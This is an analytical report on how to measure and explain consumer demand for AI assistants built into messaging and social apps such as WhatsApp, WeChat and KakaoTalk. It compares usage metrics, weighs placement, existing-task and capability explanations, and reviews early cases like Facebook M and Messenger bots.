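# Consumer Demand for AI Assistants Inside Social Networks and Messaging Apps

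## What an embedded AI assistant is and how its use is measured

Social and messaging companies have put general-purpose AI assistants inside apps that billions of people already use. Like ChatGPT, these assistants answer questions, write text and make pictures in response to requests in ordinary language. For example, someone who opens WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, to write to a friend finds a search bar with the words "Ask Meta AI or Search", as WhatsApp's product page shows. Does that person want an assistant there, and will they use it again after trying it?

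eSafety's *Meta AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that WhatsApp users now search their past conversations for a word or name through Meta AI, and can ask the assistant questions in the same search bar. Meta AI offers suggestions as soon as someone starts typing, according to WhatsApp's *More ways to use Meta AI now available for more people*. At the time of the eSafety guide, when the assistant ran on Meta's older Llama 3 model, people could mute chats with it but could not turn it off. Its presence on a phone is therefore no evidence that the owner wants it. That evidence has to come from how people use the assistant, which companies report in several measures that are easy to confuse.

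### Assistants, features and unseen AI

An embedded assistant is a general-purpose assistant inside an app that people open for another reason. A standalone assistant has its own app or website, which people open specifically to use it. Meta AI is both, since Meta includes it in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger and also offers it as a separate app. A single total for "Meta AI users" may therefore mix people who went looking for an assistant with people who came across one while using another app.

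An AI feature is narrower and does one thing inside an existing product, such as rewriting a post. WhatsApp offers to summarise unread messages when they pile up. *PC 카카오톡에서도 '챗GPT 포 카톡' 된다* (박, 2026) reported that KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messenger, added a similar summary in July 2026. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 social platforms, mentions TikTok's AI Alive, which animates still photos, as one of several content-making tools.

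Social networks also use AI in the background to rank posts, pick advertisements and look for posts that break the rules. Gao and colleagues left pages about moderation and recommendation systems out of their data. Anyone studying demand has reason to do the same, because people can choose whether to use an assistant or a rewrite button, but not whether to use Instagram's ranking system. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg spoke of using the company's newest model to improve its recommendation and advertising systems. If that works, billions of people will be using more AI without having asked for it.

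The main embedded assistants differ in how users reach them. Meta AI began in the search bar and in chats. In November 2026, WhatsApp started giving it separate named conversations in the chat list for people on a test version of the Android app, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026). Snapchat's My AI is a chatbot that appears among a user's conversations with friends. Grok has its own tab in the social network X, and people can also bring it into a public thread by tagging its account. ChatGPT for Kakao brings OpenAI's assistant into KakaoTalk. Since June 2026, people have also been able to call a ChatGPT chatbot into one-to-one and group chats by typing "@" or pressing a button, according to 백's *카카오, 카톡 채팅방서 바로 묻고 답하는 ‘챗GPT 챗봇’ 출시* (2026).

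WeChat, the Chinese app for messaging, payments and much else, has had two AI assistants. The first is Yuanbao, a standalone assistant made by WeChat's owner, Tencent. Tencent (2025) told investors that it was using AI features inside WeChat to promote Yuanbao, and Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reported that the company was building Yuanbao into comments and search. In June 2026 Tencent began testing WeChat's own assistant, Xiaowei. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* that Xiaowei takes text or speech and works through mini-programs, the small apps that run inside WeChat. Working through mini-programs makes it partly an agent, an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as booking or buying.

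### The measures

| Measure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| Exposure | People to whom an app shows an AI feature or its output, whether or not they chose to use it |
| Trial | People who use it at least once |
| Daily, weekly or monthly active users | People who use it at least once in the period, by the company's own definition of use |
| Stickiness | Daily active users divided by monthly active users |
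| Retention | The share of people who started using it and still use it after a stated time, such as 30 days |
| Intensity of use | How much each active person uses it, in messages, sessions or minutes |

News reports already conflate exposure with use. For example, eNCA's *Meta AI bot used a billion times monthly* cites Google's figure of more than 1.5 billion "users" for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results without the searcher asking for them. By the definitions above, that is a count of people exposed to the summaries.

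Stickiness is the most useful of the common measures because it converts directly into days. Take a month of 30 days and add up the number of users on each day. The total is 30 times the average daily figure, and it counts every person once for each day on which they used the product. Dividing by the number of monthly users gives the average per person:

average days of use per month = 30 × (average daily users ÷ monthly users) = 30 × stickiness

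A stickiness of 10% therefore means an average of three days of use a month. Huang's *Meta’s AI Assistant Wins Millions of Users in Challenge to ChatGPT* gives figures for Meta AI of 400 million monthly and 40 million daily users in August 2024, a stickiness of exactly 10%. The lowest possible value is one thirtieth, or about 3.3%, because everyone in the monthly count used the product on at least one day.

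An average of three days a month can come from very different patterns of use. Among 100 monthly users, all 100 might use the assistant on three days each, or about seven might use it every day while the other 93 use it only once. Fast growth also lowers the ratio for a while, because someone who joins on the 29th of a 30-day month can be counted on only two days.

Daily-use percentages are comparable only if they have the same denominator. On the October call, Zuckerberg said that about 25% of the people who had set up Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in 2026, used it on any given day. He was dividing by everyone who had ever set Muse up, including those who had since dropped it, whereas stickiness divides by monthly users. Muse cannot have more monthly users than people who set it up, so its stickiness must be at least 25% and may be a good deal higher. The 25% is not directly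 comparable with Meta AI's old 10%, which is a different ratio.

Tencent first published a usage figure for Xiaowei in November 2026, reporting 30 million daily users, according to iFeng's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). In *小微日活3000万*, the Chinese columnist 卫夕指北 (2026) divided this by WeChat's 1.45 billion monthly accounts and got about 2%. That percentage measures Xiaowei's reach within WeChat but gives little information about how often its users return. It also understates uptake among people who have access to the assistant, because Tencent's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026) describes Xiaowei as still in a limited but widening test.

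Analysts measure retention by following a cohort, a group of people who started at the same time. "Retained after 30 days" can mean that a person used the product on exactly the thirtieth day, or at any time in the month that followed. The second definition gives a much higher number for the same people.

### An invented example

This hypothetical example shows how the measures fit together. Suppose 3 billion people could use an assistant inside a messaging app. Half of them see it in the first month, so 1.5 billion people are exposed. Of those, 40% try it that month, so the company can announce 600 million monthly active users. After 30 days, 10% of the people who tried it return, which is 60 million people.

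Both figures are correct, with 600 million being 20% of the people who could use the assistant and 60 million being 2%. A company that wanted to show the strength of its distribution would publish the larger figure, but a reader who took it as the number of habitual users would overestimate that number tenfold.

In the second month of the example, 900 million of the 1.5 billion people who see the assistant have not yet tried it. If 40% of them do so that month, they add 360 million new users to the 60 million who came back, for a monthly total of 420 million. On the same assumptions, and if returning users stay, the total falls to 312 million in the third month. It then keeps falling towards 150 million, which is 10% of everyone who saw the assistant.

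But suppose in the second month the company also shows the assistant to the other 1.5 billion people. They try it at the same rate, which adds 600 million users and brings the monthly total to 1.02 billion, up from 600 million in the first month. The assistant has become no better at bringing people back, but an observer who sees only monthly totals cannot tell whether the total rose because more people were shown the assistant or because people are coming to like it.

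### Novelty use and sustained use

Most of the 600 million in the example are novelty users. They tried the assistant out of curiosity or because of an on-screen prompt, and their use fades once the feature is familiar. Sustained use is repeated use that continues after the novelty and any promotion have ended. Demand has to be judged by sustained use, because almost any new button in an app with billions of users will attract many first taps.

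Monthly user counts and trial counts cannot separate lasting use from brief trial. Stickiness helps somewhat because it measures how often people use the assistant, but it mixes this week's newcomers with people who started a year ago. The best evidence is retention by cohort over several months. If the share still using the assistant drops from 100% to 10% and then stays near 10%, those who remain have probably found a lasting use for it, perhaps for something they already did before it arrived. If the share keeps falling, the product depends on new users to sustain its usage. Intensity of use within the same cohort is a useful second check, because people who stay but send fewer messages each month may be about to stop.

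Embedding makes the test harder in one respect, because the promotion never stops. After a standalone app's launch and advertising campaign, there is a quieter period in which its makers can see who still opens it. In WhatsApp, the search bar invites people to use Meta AI every time they look at it, so it is hard to know whether someone who still uses the assistant after a year would have looked for it without the prompt. A company could find out by removing the prompt for a random group of users and counting how many still sought out the assistant. Without such an experiment, even good retention figures reflect both the product's appeal and its placement.

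Company statements seldom give enough detail to make such distinctions. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that "engagement per person" in Meta AI had more than doubled since April, when new models began to arrive. He did not define the measure. The increase could reflect more days of use or longer conversations on the same number of days, and engagement may still be low if it started from a low base.

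### Why embedded counts run high

When Meta AI passed a billion monthly users, Engadget's *Meta AI already has 1 billion active users* said readers might be among them, "accidentally or otherwise". McKay's *Meta AI Hits 1 Billion Users* also said it was unclear how many people sought out the assistant and how many encountered it passively in Meta's apps, a doubt McKay had raised earlier in *Meta AI Hits 400 Million Monthly Users*. None of these articles estimates the number of passive users, but simple arithmetic shows how large it could be.

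Suppose that all 1.5 billion people who see the assistant in the invented app open the app every day, that none of them wants the assistant, and that each has a 1% chance per day of triggering it by mistake while searching for a friend's name. About 15 million people trigger it each day, and the chance that a given person does so at least once in 30 days is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If the company counts these mistakes as use, it has about 390 million monthly users even though there is no demand for the assistant.

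Retention doesn't reliably screen out accidental use. Of the people who open the assistant by accident in one month, 26% will do so again in the next by chance alone. The looser definition would count them all as retained, giving a rate well above the 10% of people who truly returned in the earlier example. Under the strict definition, which counts only use on exactly the thirtieth day, retention would be 1%. Stickiness would be 3.8%, and a value so close to the minimum of 3.3% is a reason to suspect that people are opening the assistant by accident.

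Real slips are surely less regular than this, and a sensible company would filter many of them out. The user count depends on what the company accepts as use. It might require a person to send the assistant a message, or just to open its window. It might count someone who picks a suggestion that appeared while they were searching for something else. Tencent described Xiaowei's 30 million daily users as "interacting", which suggests that it leaves out people who only saw the assistant, but the figure also covers more than 30 entry points across WeChat. Definitions can differ within one company, too. When Meta (2023) published user numbers for its platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act, it warned that they might differ from the user metrics it reported elsewhere.

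### Low counts and value

Low usage counts can also understate an assistant's value, because some tasks are rare but matter a lot to the user. Someone who asks an assistant to translate a letter from a landlord, and needs nothing else that month, adds one day to the count, the same as someone who tapped the wrong part of the search bar. Similarly, a summary of unread messages is useful only when messages have piled up. On the October call, Zuckerberg said that more than a quarter of Muse's users shopped with it and that their average purchase was over $200. A few such days a year could matter more to the user, and to Meta, than daily small talk with a chatbot.

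Group chats also make users harder to count. WhatsApp's product page shows Meta AI giving travel tips to a group of friends planning a trip. One friend asks, and everyone in the group can read the answer. Depending on how a user is defined, the count could include only the friend who asked or the whole group.

Minutes of use are a similarly flawed measure of intensity, because a better assistant may finish sooner. To tell a rare but valuable use from an accidental one, an analyst needs to know what the person asked for and whether they got it. Counts of active users don't include that information.

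## Three explanations of mass demand: an existing task, placement and capability

User counts also don't show why people used an assistant. Someone who asks Meta AI to translate a message may have needed a translation anyway, may have tapped the search bar because it was there, or may have come back after hearing that the assistant had improved. These motives match three general explanations of mass demand. The existing-task explanation is that people adopt a tool to do something they already wanted to do. The placement explanation is that people use whatever is in front of them. The capability explanation is that early models were too weak to be worth using regularly, and that better ones will create the demand. Whether Meta should build a narrower product, a more prominent button or a better model depends on which explanation is right.

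### The existing-task argument

The best-known version comes from management theory. Christensen, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Know Your Customers' “Jobs to Be Done”*, argued that people "hire" a product to do a job. If it does the job well, they hire it again, and if it does the job badly, they "fire" it and look for something else. Christensen and colleagues also point out that a product's rivals for a job need not be products. When someone owes a friend a birthday message, asking Meta AI to write one has to beat reusing last year's message or sending a cake emoji, which takes a second.

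People can see what a translation app is for from its name, but an open text box leaves them to think of a task, guess whether the assistant can do it, and put the request into words. If most people won't do that more than a few times, many will try a general assistant but few will make a habit of using it, apart from those who happen to find a task it suits.

In *GenAI's adoption puzzle* (May 2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans estimated that between 5% and 15% of people had a use for generative AI every day, while at least twice as many knew how to use it but found it useful only about once a week. He thought this infrequent use might be a "time problem", which would pass as models matured and people formed new habits, or a "product problem", in which case most people would come to use the technology as features inside other products.

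By February 2026 ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, still thought that most of them had no daily use for it. Someone who can't think of anything to ask this week may have what he calls the "blank screen problem", which a better model would not necessarily solve. His evidence for light use was that 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. He also said that this 80% used ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, which doesn't follow. Someone who sent two messages every day would have sent only 730 that year and would be in the 80%, as would many people who joined in the autumn. The figure shows that most people used ChatGPT lightly, but some of them may have used it daily.

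Research on workplace software measured a similar idea long before chatbots. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, proposed that whether people use a system depends largely on whether they believe it will help them do their job better (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). Researchers call this the technology acceptance model. Davis wrote survey questions for each belief and compared the answers with how much people said they used particular programs. In one study, current use had a correlation of 0.63 with usefulness and 0.45 with ease of use. In another, people's predictions of their own future use had correlations of 0.85 and 0.59.

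Squaring the correlations in the first study shows that usefulness shares about 40% of its variation with usage, and ease of use about 20%. Davis also found signs that ease of use works partly through usefulness, because people judge an easy system to be more useful. If the results carry over to messaging apps, saving people a trip to another app will increase use of an assistant less than giving them a good reason to ask it something.

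Carrying these findings over requires caution because Davis studied software for work and relied on people's own accounts of their use. *Perceived Usefulness, Ease of Use, and Usage of Information Technology* (Adams, Nelson and Todd, 1992) repeated the work with users of messaging systems, and *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* replaced self-reports with measured use of an email system. A correlation between perceived usefulness and use also doesn't show which causes the other. People may use a program because they find it useful, or find it useful because they have had to use it and have learned how.

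Some products seem to have succeeded without serving an existing task. When Evans was a telecoms analyst in 2000, everyone asked him what the "killer app" for 3G mobile networks would be. He now thinks this was the wrong question, because people just wanted the internet in their pocket. In a 2025 essay quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Evans argued that new kinds of computing tend to succeed at something other than the old task, which they may take 20 years to handle. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) recalls that the company was "shocked" by how fast people adopted ChatGPT and by the creative uses they found, so many people evidently got past the blank screen without much help.

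The existing-task explanation can be made to fit any successful product, because someone who is free to name the task afterwards will always find one. A defender can answer that the tasks already existed, since people wrote letters, did homework and typed questions into Google. Even the mobile game Pokémon Go helped people pass the time, which Christensen and colleagues list as one of the "little" jobs. But unpopular games also help people pass the time, so a task that broad cannot explain why people chose one product over another.

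To be testable, the argument needs a task that someone names before launch, with signs that people already spent time or money on it or had tried to do it. It would then count against the argument if people kept returning to an assistant for months mainly to do things they had never attempted. It would also count against it if an assistant did a common task better and faster than the old method, at the moment people needed it, and they still dropped it. People who adopt one product for a task usually stop using another, so a third test is whether the assistant replaces older methods. If people use Meta AI to look up facts, they should look up fewer facts elsewhere.

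### The placement argument

Rival assistants look much alike to ordinary users, and few people want to make the effort to compare them. Most will therefore use whichever is easiest to reach, and the owner of a large network decides which one that is. If this is right, Meta has a great advantage over any company that must first persuade people to install something.

Evans accepts much of this. He describes the chatbot as an input box and an output box, which leaves little room to make one stand out, and he attributes the rapid gains of Google's Gemini and Meta AI largely to distribution. He draws a comparison with Netscape, the early web browser that lost to Microsoft's browser after Microsoft used its control of Windows to promote it. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* also suggests that growth could continue or speed up as companies build AI into widely used products.

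The best experimental evidence comes from web search. *An engine not a camera* (2024) used a browser extension to swap Google's first result with the second or third. The swaps significantly changed what people clicked, although the results themselves were the same.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested a more powerful kind of placement, the default search engine. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users in spring 2024 and recorded their searches with a browser extension until two months after the first survey. Nearly all the participants used Google. They randomly assigned these Google users to groups, and comparing the groups separates several reasons why a default might matter.

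| Group of Google users | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches near the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Gave unrelated instructions about bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted as their default and showed them how to set it | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Offered payment for two weeks on Bing, then asked people to choose | 22% |
| Default change | Offered $10 for two days on Bing, then left people alone | About 40% |

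The active-choice result shows that very few Google users were staying only because switching was a nuisance, since they chose Google when asked directly. But after two weeks on Bing, 33% of those who had switched for $10 kept it when they had to choose again without payment. Two thirds of those who kept Bing and answered an exit survey said it was better than they had expected.

An even larger share of the default-change group stayed with Bing because nobody prompted its members to choose again. When the researchers asked those who still used Bing why they had stayed, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. So placement seems to have worked both because people learned they had underrated Bing and because some were not paying attention. The groups differed in how long they had to use Bing and what they were offered, and the default-change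 group had only 136 people, so the gap between 22% and 40% is only a rough estimate of the effect of inattention.

Allcott and colleagues express the same idea in a model. For people whose browser starts with Google, it reduces to:

Bing's share = (1 − φ) × S(Bing's perceived advantage − switching cost)

Here φ is the share of people who never think about the choice, and S is the share of everyone else who would pick Bing, given its perceived quality and the cost of switching. The researchers estimate φ at 34% and the switching cost at close to zero. Even if every attentive person came to prefer Bing, it could win at most 66% of these users. Being the default can give a product a large share from people who would prefer another one. In the researchers' simulation, making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but leave the average consumer $73 a year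 worse off, because many people would use Bing while strongly preferring Google.

In the experiment, using Bing also changed how useful people thought it was, which is a reason to doubt that Davis's link between perceived usefulness and use runs only one way. People who accepted $10 to try Bing rated its overall quality relative to Google more than half a standard deviation higher afterwards.

This carries over only partly to an assistant in a messenger. People who do nothing keep using the default search engine, but in WhatsApp they keep messaging without using Meta AI. Inattention therefore mostly works against an embedded assistant. The exceptions are cases where the company has built the assistant into something people already do, such as searching their chats, and summaries or suggestions that appear automatically.

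The participants already made about 11 searches a day before the experiment, and they made about 11 a day during it. Changing the default altered which search engine they used, but there is no sign that it created a lasting wish to search more. These results fit the more modest argument that placement determines which product people use for an existing task, and give little support to the idea that placement can create a new task.

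Learning from exposure could carry over to assistants more easily, since many people may underrate an assistant they have never tried. But exposure helps only a product that is better than people expect, and if they already expect too much of an assistant, trying it will lead them to avoid it. Two weeks on Google produced no comparable shift among the few participants who began as Bing users. Afterwards they made 16% of their searches on Google, compared with 18% for Bing users whom the researchers had simply asked to choose a search engine.

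Placement does not easily explain ChatGPT's popularity. OpenAI owned no social network, phone system or search engine when it launched ChatGPT, which still had the largest user base in early 2026, even though Google and Meta could put their assistants in front of billions of people. Evans notes that ChatGPT had constant media coverage and that anyone could use it through a website. If placement includes such coverage and every other way of hearing about a product, the term is as broad as "pass the time", and the argument no longer implies that network owners have the advantage.

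Threads, the text-based social app that Meta launched to Instagram's users, is harder to interpret. It initially grew at least as fast as ChatGPT. In September 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, judged that it had ended up "something of a dud". Yet in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Meta presents Threads as the model for its newer apps, which it plans to grow by recommending them to people likely to be interested. Whichever judgement is right, the early growth shows that Instagram could get many people to try an app, though it did not determine how many would keep using it.

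Hiding the prompts from a random group of users would test this argument directly. If most of them used the assistant as much as before, placement was not keeping them there. The argument also implies that two assistants equally prominent in similar apps should keep similar shares of their users, so a large and lasting difference would count against its strong form.

### The capability argument

The capability argument is that people tried early models and left disappointed because the models made mistakes, lost track of long requests and could not carry out tasks with several steps. As models improve, asking one becomes quicker and safer than doing the work oneself for more and more tasks. Because one model can do many tasks, companies need not build and sell a separate product for each, so demand should rise as the model improves, even if the text box stays the same.

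*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that one general model can serve many uses. It says that people can consult a language model much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, so fitting it into existing work is close to trivial. It also argues that the most eager adopters determine the pace of adoption, regardless of what cautious institutions do. Its examples include a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI to help write code. The group expected all the figures it cited to rise.

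OpenAI's plans rest partly on a similar hope. According to Evans, ads in ChatGPT are meant partly to fund access to the most powerful models for the 90% or more of users who don't pay, in the expectation that they will use ChatGPT more.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the main case against this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They borrow from the theory of how innovations spread and separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, gives an example: creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the later adaptation of organisations, laws and norms. Each stage has its own speed limit. Better models speed up the first stage, but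 people still have to learn what a product is good for, and organisations still have to change how they work. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the essay, the large economic and social effects will therefore take decades.

Narayanan cites an August 2024 survey to show the gap between trying AI and relying on it. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In the newsletter, he and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion", a distinction close to the one between exposure and use. They make a similar objection to the well-known chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. They argue that curious early adopters produced that growth, and a year later the total had apparently reached only 200 million.

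Only part of their argument applies to an assistant in a messenger, because people don't need a regulator's approval or a new management structure to ask WhatsApp for a recipe. Developers still have to turn a capable model into a product that suits people, and people still need time to learn what it can do for them. Both points are close to the existing-task argument.

Critics of the essay first reply that adoption has been fast. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extended the historical trend in how quickly technologies spread and got a typical adoption time of around ten years. Just under two years after ChatGPT's launch, 10% of the US population used it weekly, and about six months later 30% did. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans surveyed said they used generative AI by May 2026. Narayanan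 and Kapoor answer that ChatGPT users, unlike the first users of personal computers, don't need an expensive new machine, and that such comparisons often ignore how much people use the product.

AI Futures Project also disputes the use of hours as a measure, because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed how they shop. The objection is fair, since low hours, like a low count, can hide a valuable use of an assistant. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens instead disputes the inference that gradual effects would make AI a continuation of earlier technologies.

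The two camps disagree even about the present. AI Futures Project cites the 76% of doctors who used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The survey's question is much narrower. For consumer assistants, the main question is whether light use is an early stage of heavy use. If it is, Evans's "time problem" is the right explanation, and the capability argument may be premature rather than wrong.

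Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and they call it a very weak claim. Few people would deny that habits take time to form, and without a date or a threshold, no rate of adoption could prove the claim wrong. The capability argument is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always explain low use by saying that the models aren't good enough yet.

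The history of the more capable "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, counts against the capability argument. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced them in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Limits on free accounts may explain part of this. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with an automatic switch that chose between quick and thinking models for each request, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. This increase came largely from the switch's selections, so it does not show that people wanted longer reasoning or noticed it.

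A defender of the capability argument could reply that the thinking models were better mostly on tests. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* observes that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work. Someone who wants a dinner recipe may gain nothing from a model that is better at competition mathematics. This reply saves the capability argument but narrows it to improvements in things people want done.

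Differences between companies support the same conclusion. In February 2026 Evans observed that Anthropic's Claude models regularly topped benchmarks, but hardly any consumers had heard of them. Meta's user numbers seemed good even though people in the technology industry had dismissed its Llama 4 model as a fiasco. This evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic was not trying hard to win consumers and Meta's counts may include many accidental users.

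Allcott and colleagues tested the effect of quality by having their extension secretly reverse the order of the ordinary results on each page for some of the people who accepted $10 to use Bing. These people rated Bing's quality lower than the others did, but Bing's share fell by only about 3.4 percentage points. That effect could not be distinguished from zero, though the true drop could be as large as 9 points. People apparently put up with a noticeably worse version of a familiar service. The capability argument, however, is about services that do something the old one could not do at all, and the researchers did not test how people respond to those.

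AI companies themselves no longer treat capability as enough. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, and accepts that better models alone do not bring economic benefits. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella had both taken up this theme. The theme suits companies that sell AI, since it attributes the shortfall to how people use the models. But if the gap grows as models improve, as OpenAI thinks it does, something other than capability is limiting use.

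A fair test of the capability argument would give people a much better model without changing the prompts or the design. The argument would fail if new users dropped the assistant as quickly as before and lapsed users stayed away. Whoever ran the test would have to specify in advance how much better the model had to be, and at which tasks. Companies rarely provide such a test because they tend to change the model, prompts and design together. For example, Meta's reported 60% rise in daily users of Meta AI followed both a new model and a rebuilt assistant.

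### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations can be partly true. Placement might bring people to an assistant, an existing task might determine who stays, and capability might determine which tasks the assistant can take on. That combination is plausible, but it fits almost any result unless someone specifies how much each part contributes, so the table gives the predictions of each explanation on its own. Good retention alone would not distinguish them, because all three allow for it. Changes in retention after a company removes a prompt or improves a model are more informative.

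| | Existing task | Placement | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial | Highest where the app offers help with a familiar task at the moment people need it | Rises with the number of people who see the assistant and the prominence of the prompt | Jumps after a much better model, partly because lapsed users return |
| Retention | High among people with a recurring task that the assistant does better than their old method, and low among the rest | Holds up while the prompt stays, and falls when the company removes it | Improves from one model to the next, with the same prompts and design |
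| Range of uses | A few recurring uses, most of them things people did before | Mostly what the app suggests, or what people already do in that part of it | Widens with each model, towards longer and harder requests |
| Response to a better model | Small, unless the model improves a task that people already bring to it | Little or none | Large, even if nothing else changes |

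## Case histories: assistants launched inside social apps before and after ChatGPT

Companies began putting assistants into messaging apps seven years before ChatGPT. Some had human helpers, some appeared at the top of every user's screen, and some did little beyond chat, so comparing their histories is a rough way to test the three explanations.

### Facebook M

In August 2015 Facebook (now Meta) began testing M, a personal assistant inside Messenger. M carried out requests that people typed in ordinary language, so it was an agent as well as an embedded assistant. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, said M could buy things, have gifts delivered, and book restaurants, travel and appointments (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta keeps trying to make digital assistants happen*).

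M could do all this because people did much of the work. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* explains that software drafted each reply, and a contractor sent the draft if it made sense or wrote a better one if it didn't. Either way, the software gained an example to learn from. Facebook expected the software to need less help over time, until the company could offer M to everyone. In November 2015, Marcus thought there was "a good chance" of this.

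The test group grew from a few hundred people to a few thousand. Testers used M to buy cinema tickets and order piñatas for office birthday parties, The Information reported in *Behind Facebook's Messenger Missteps*. M also drew pictures and sent parrots to a news organisation. Some of these requests look like novelty use, by people testing what a free assistant would do. Reports of the test don't give the share of testers who kept using M after the first few weeks.

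The human help was expensive. Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders* reported that "a few dozen" trainers were serving a few hundred people. If that meant 40 trainers for 400 people, Messenger's 700 million users would have needed 70 million trainers at the same ratio. M could reach the public only if software took over nearly all the work.

Open-ended requests made M much harder to automate. A company can automate one kind of errand by collecting many examples of it, but when people can ask for anything, there are fewer examples of each kind. According to The Information's source, Facebook's researchers first estimated that M would need tens of thousands of queries before it could book a restaurant without human help, then raised the estimate to many millions. If 3,000 testers had each made one request a day and a tenth of the requests had been for restaurants,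 Facebook would have collected about 110,000 examples a year and needed about 45 years to reach 5 million. A larger test would have gathered them faster, but Facebook would have had to pay for more trainers.

M's leader, Laurent Landowski, told *MIT Technology Review* that the goal was sometimes said to be three or five years away, "But maybe it's 10 years or more". Big Medium's *Facebook's Perfect Impossible Chatbot* quotes the passage.

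In 2017 Facebook gave all American Messenger users a much smaller version of M. Opus Research's *The New M* (2017) lists its six functions: suggesting stickers, making payments, sharing a location, coordinating plans, starting a poll and hailing a ride. Each follows a fixed pattern that software can handle. If a friend asked "Where are you?", for example, M offered to send the user's location. Facebook closed the original assistant on 19 January 2018. It told CNNMoney that it had started the project "to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant" (*Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant*, 2018). Facebook kept the suggestions and said it was very pleased with them.

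M failed because Facebook could not supply it cheaply, so its closure is weak evidence about demand. The case does not test the capability argument, because a contractor stepped in whenever the software fell short. The functions that Facebook kept give some support to the existing-task explanation, because people were already doing all of those things in their chats. The case has no bearing on placement, because Facebook never released the full assistant to the public.

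Fox Business' *Facebook's "M" Was Always Doomed* gave another explanation for M's failure, citing two fatal flaws: it worked only by text, and it sat inside a messaging service. ChatGPT's later success as a text box showed that the first isn't fatal. The second is harder to judge from M because so few people could use it.

### The Messenger bots

In April 2016 Facebook opened Messenger to bots made by other companies. A shopper could message a clothes shop much as they would a friend, and software would reply. Zuckerberg implied that AI would take over work that businesses paid people to do, according to The Register's *Confirmed* (2017).

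Accounts of what followed usually mention a "70% failure rate". The number comes from a February 2017 article in The Information, *How Messenger and "M" Are Shifting Gears*, which reported that the bots and M had difficulty fulfilling requests without human help. According to Dice's *Bots*, the article reported that about 30% of requests were fulfilled in testing. MediaPost put the remaining 70% in a headline, *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate*, and the marketing site Netimperative wrote that 70% of Facebook's chatbot interactions had failed.

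The original figure therefore measures how often software needed a person to step in, not how often customers left without an answer. It was also an average, which can hide a large gap between a bot that gives the weather and one that handles complaints.

A year after the launch, 78% of Americans did not know that chatbots existed, according to MarTech's *Facebook Messenger makes chatbots easier to find and use*. Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot* reported that the clothing retailer Everlane, one of Facebook's first partners, gave up its bot and said it would rather stick with email.

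Facebook responded by letting businesses replace free typing with menus. Syd Lawrence, whose company built bots, told The Register that people "prefer to press the buttons rather than type". Lawrence was selling bots with buttons, but Facebook had reached a similar view. Facebook also tried to make bots easier to find by adding a Discover tab in 2017, where people could browse bots and businesses. It began phasing the tab out two years later, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook is ditching the Messenger discover tab*, even though Messenger had more than 1.3 billion monthly users, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook To Nix Messenger's Discover Tab*.

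The existing-task explanation fits this case best. People could already hear from shops in other ways, and email worked better for Everlane. The Discover tab is only weak evidence against the placement explanation, because people had to open it and search, whereas they come across Meta AI's search bar while doing something they would do anyway. Weak software clearly played a part too. But the bots became more useful when buttons replaced the AI, which suggests that the empty text box was itself an obstacle, as Evans later argued of ChatGPT.

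### Smart speakers

The best records of how people live with a general assistant come from homes with smart speakers, such as Amazon's Echo or Google Home. People choose to buy these speakers, unlike embedded assistants, but users of both have to think of something to ask. *He Is Just Like Me* (Garg and Sengupta, 2020) cites industry forecasts that more than half of American households would own a smart speaker by some point between 2020 and 2022.

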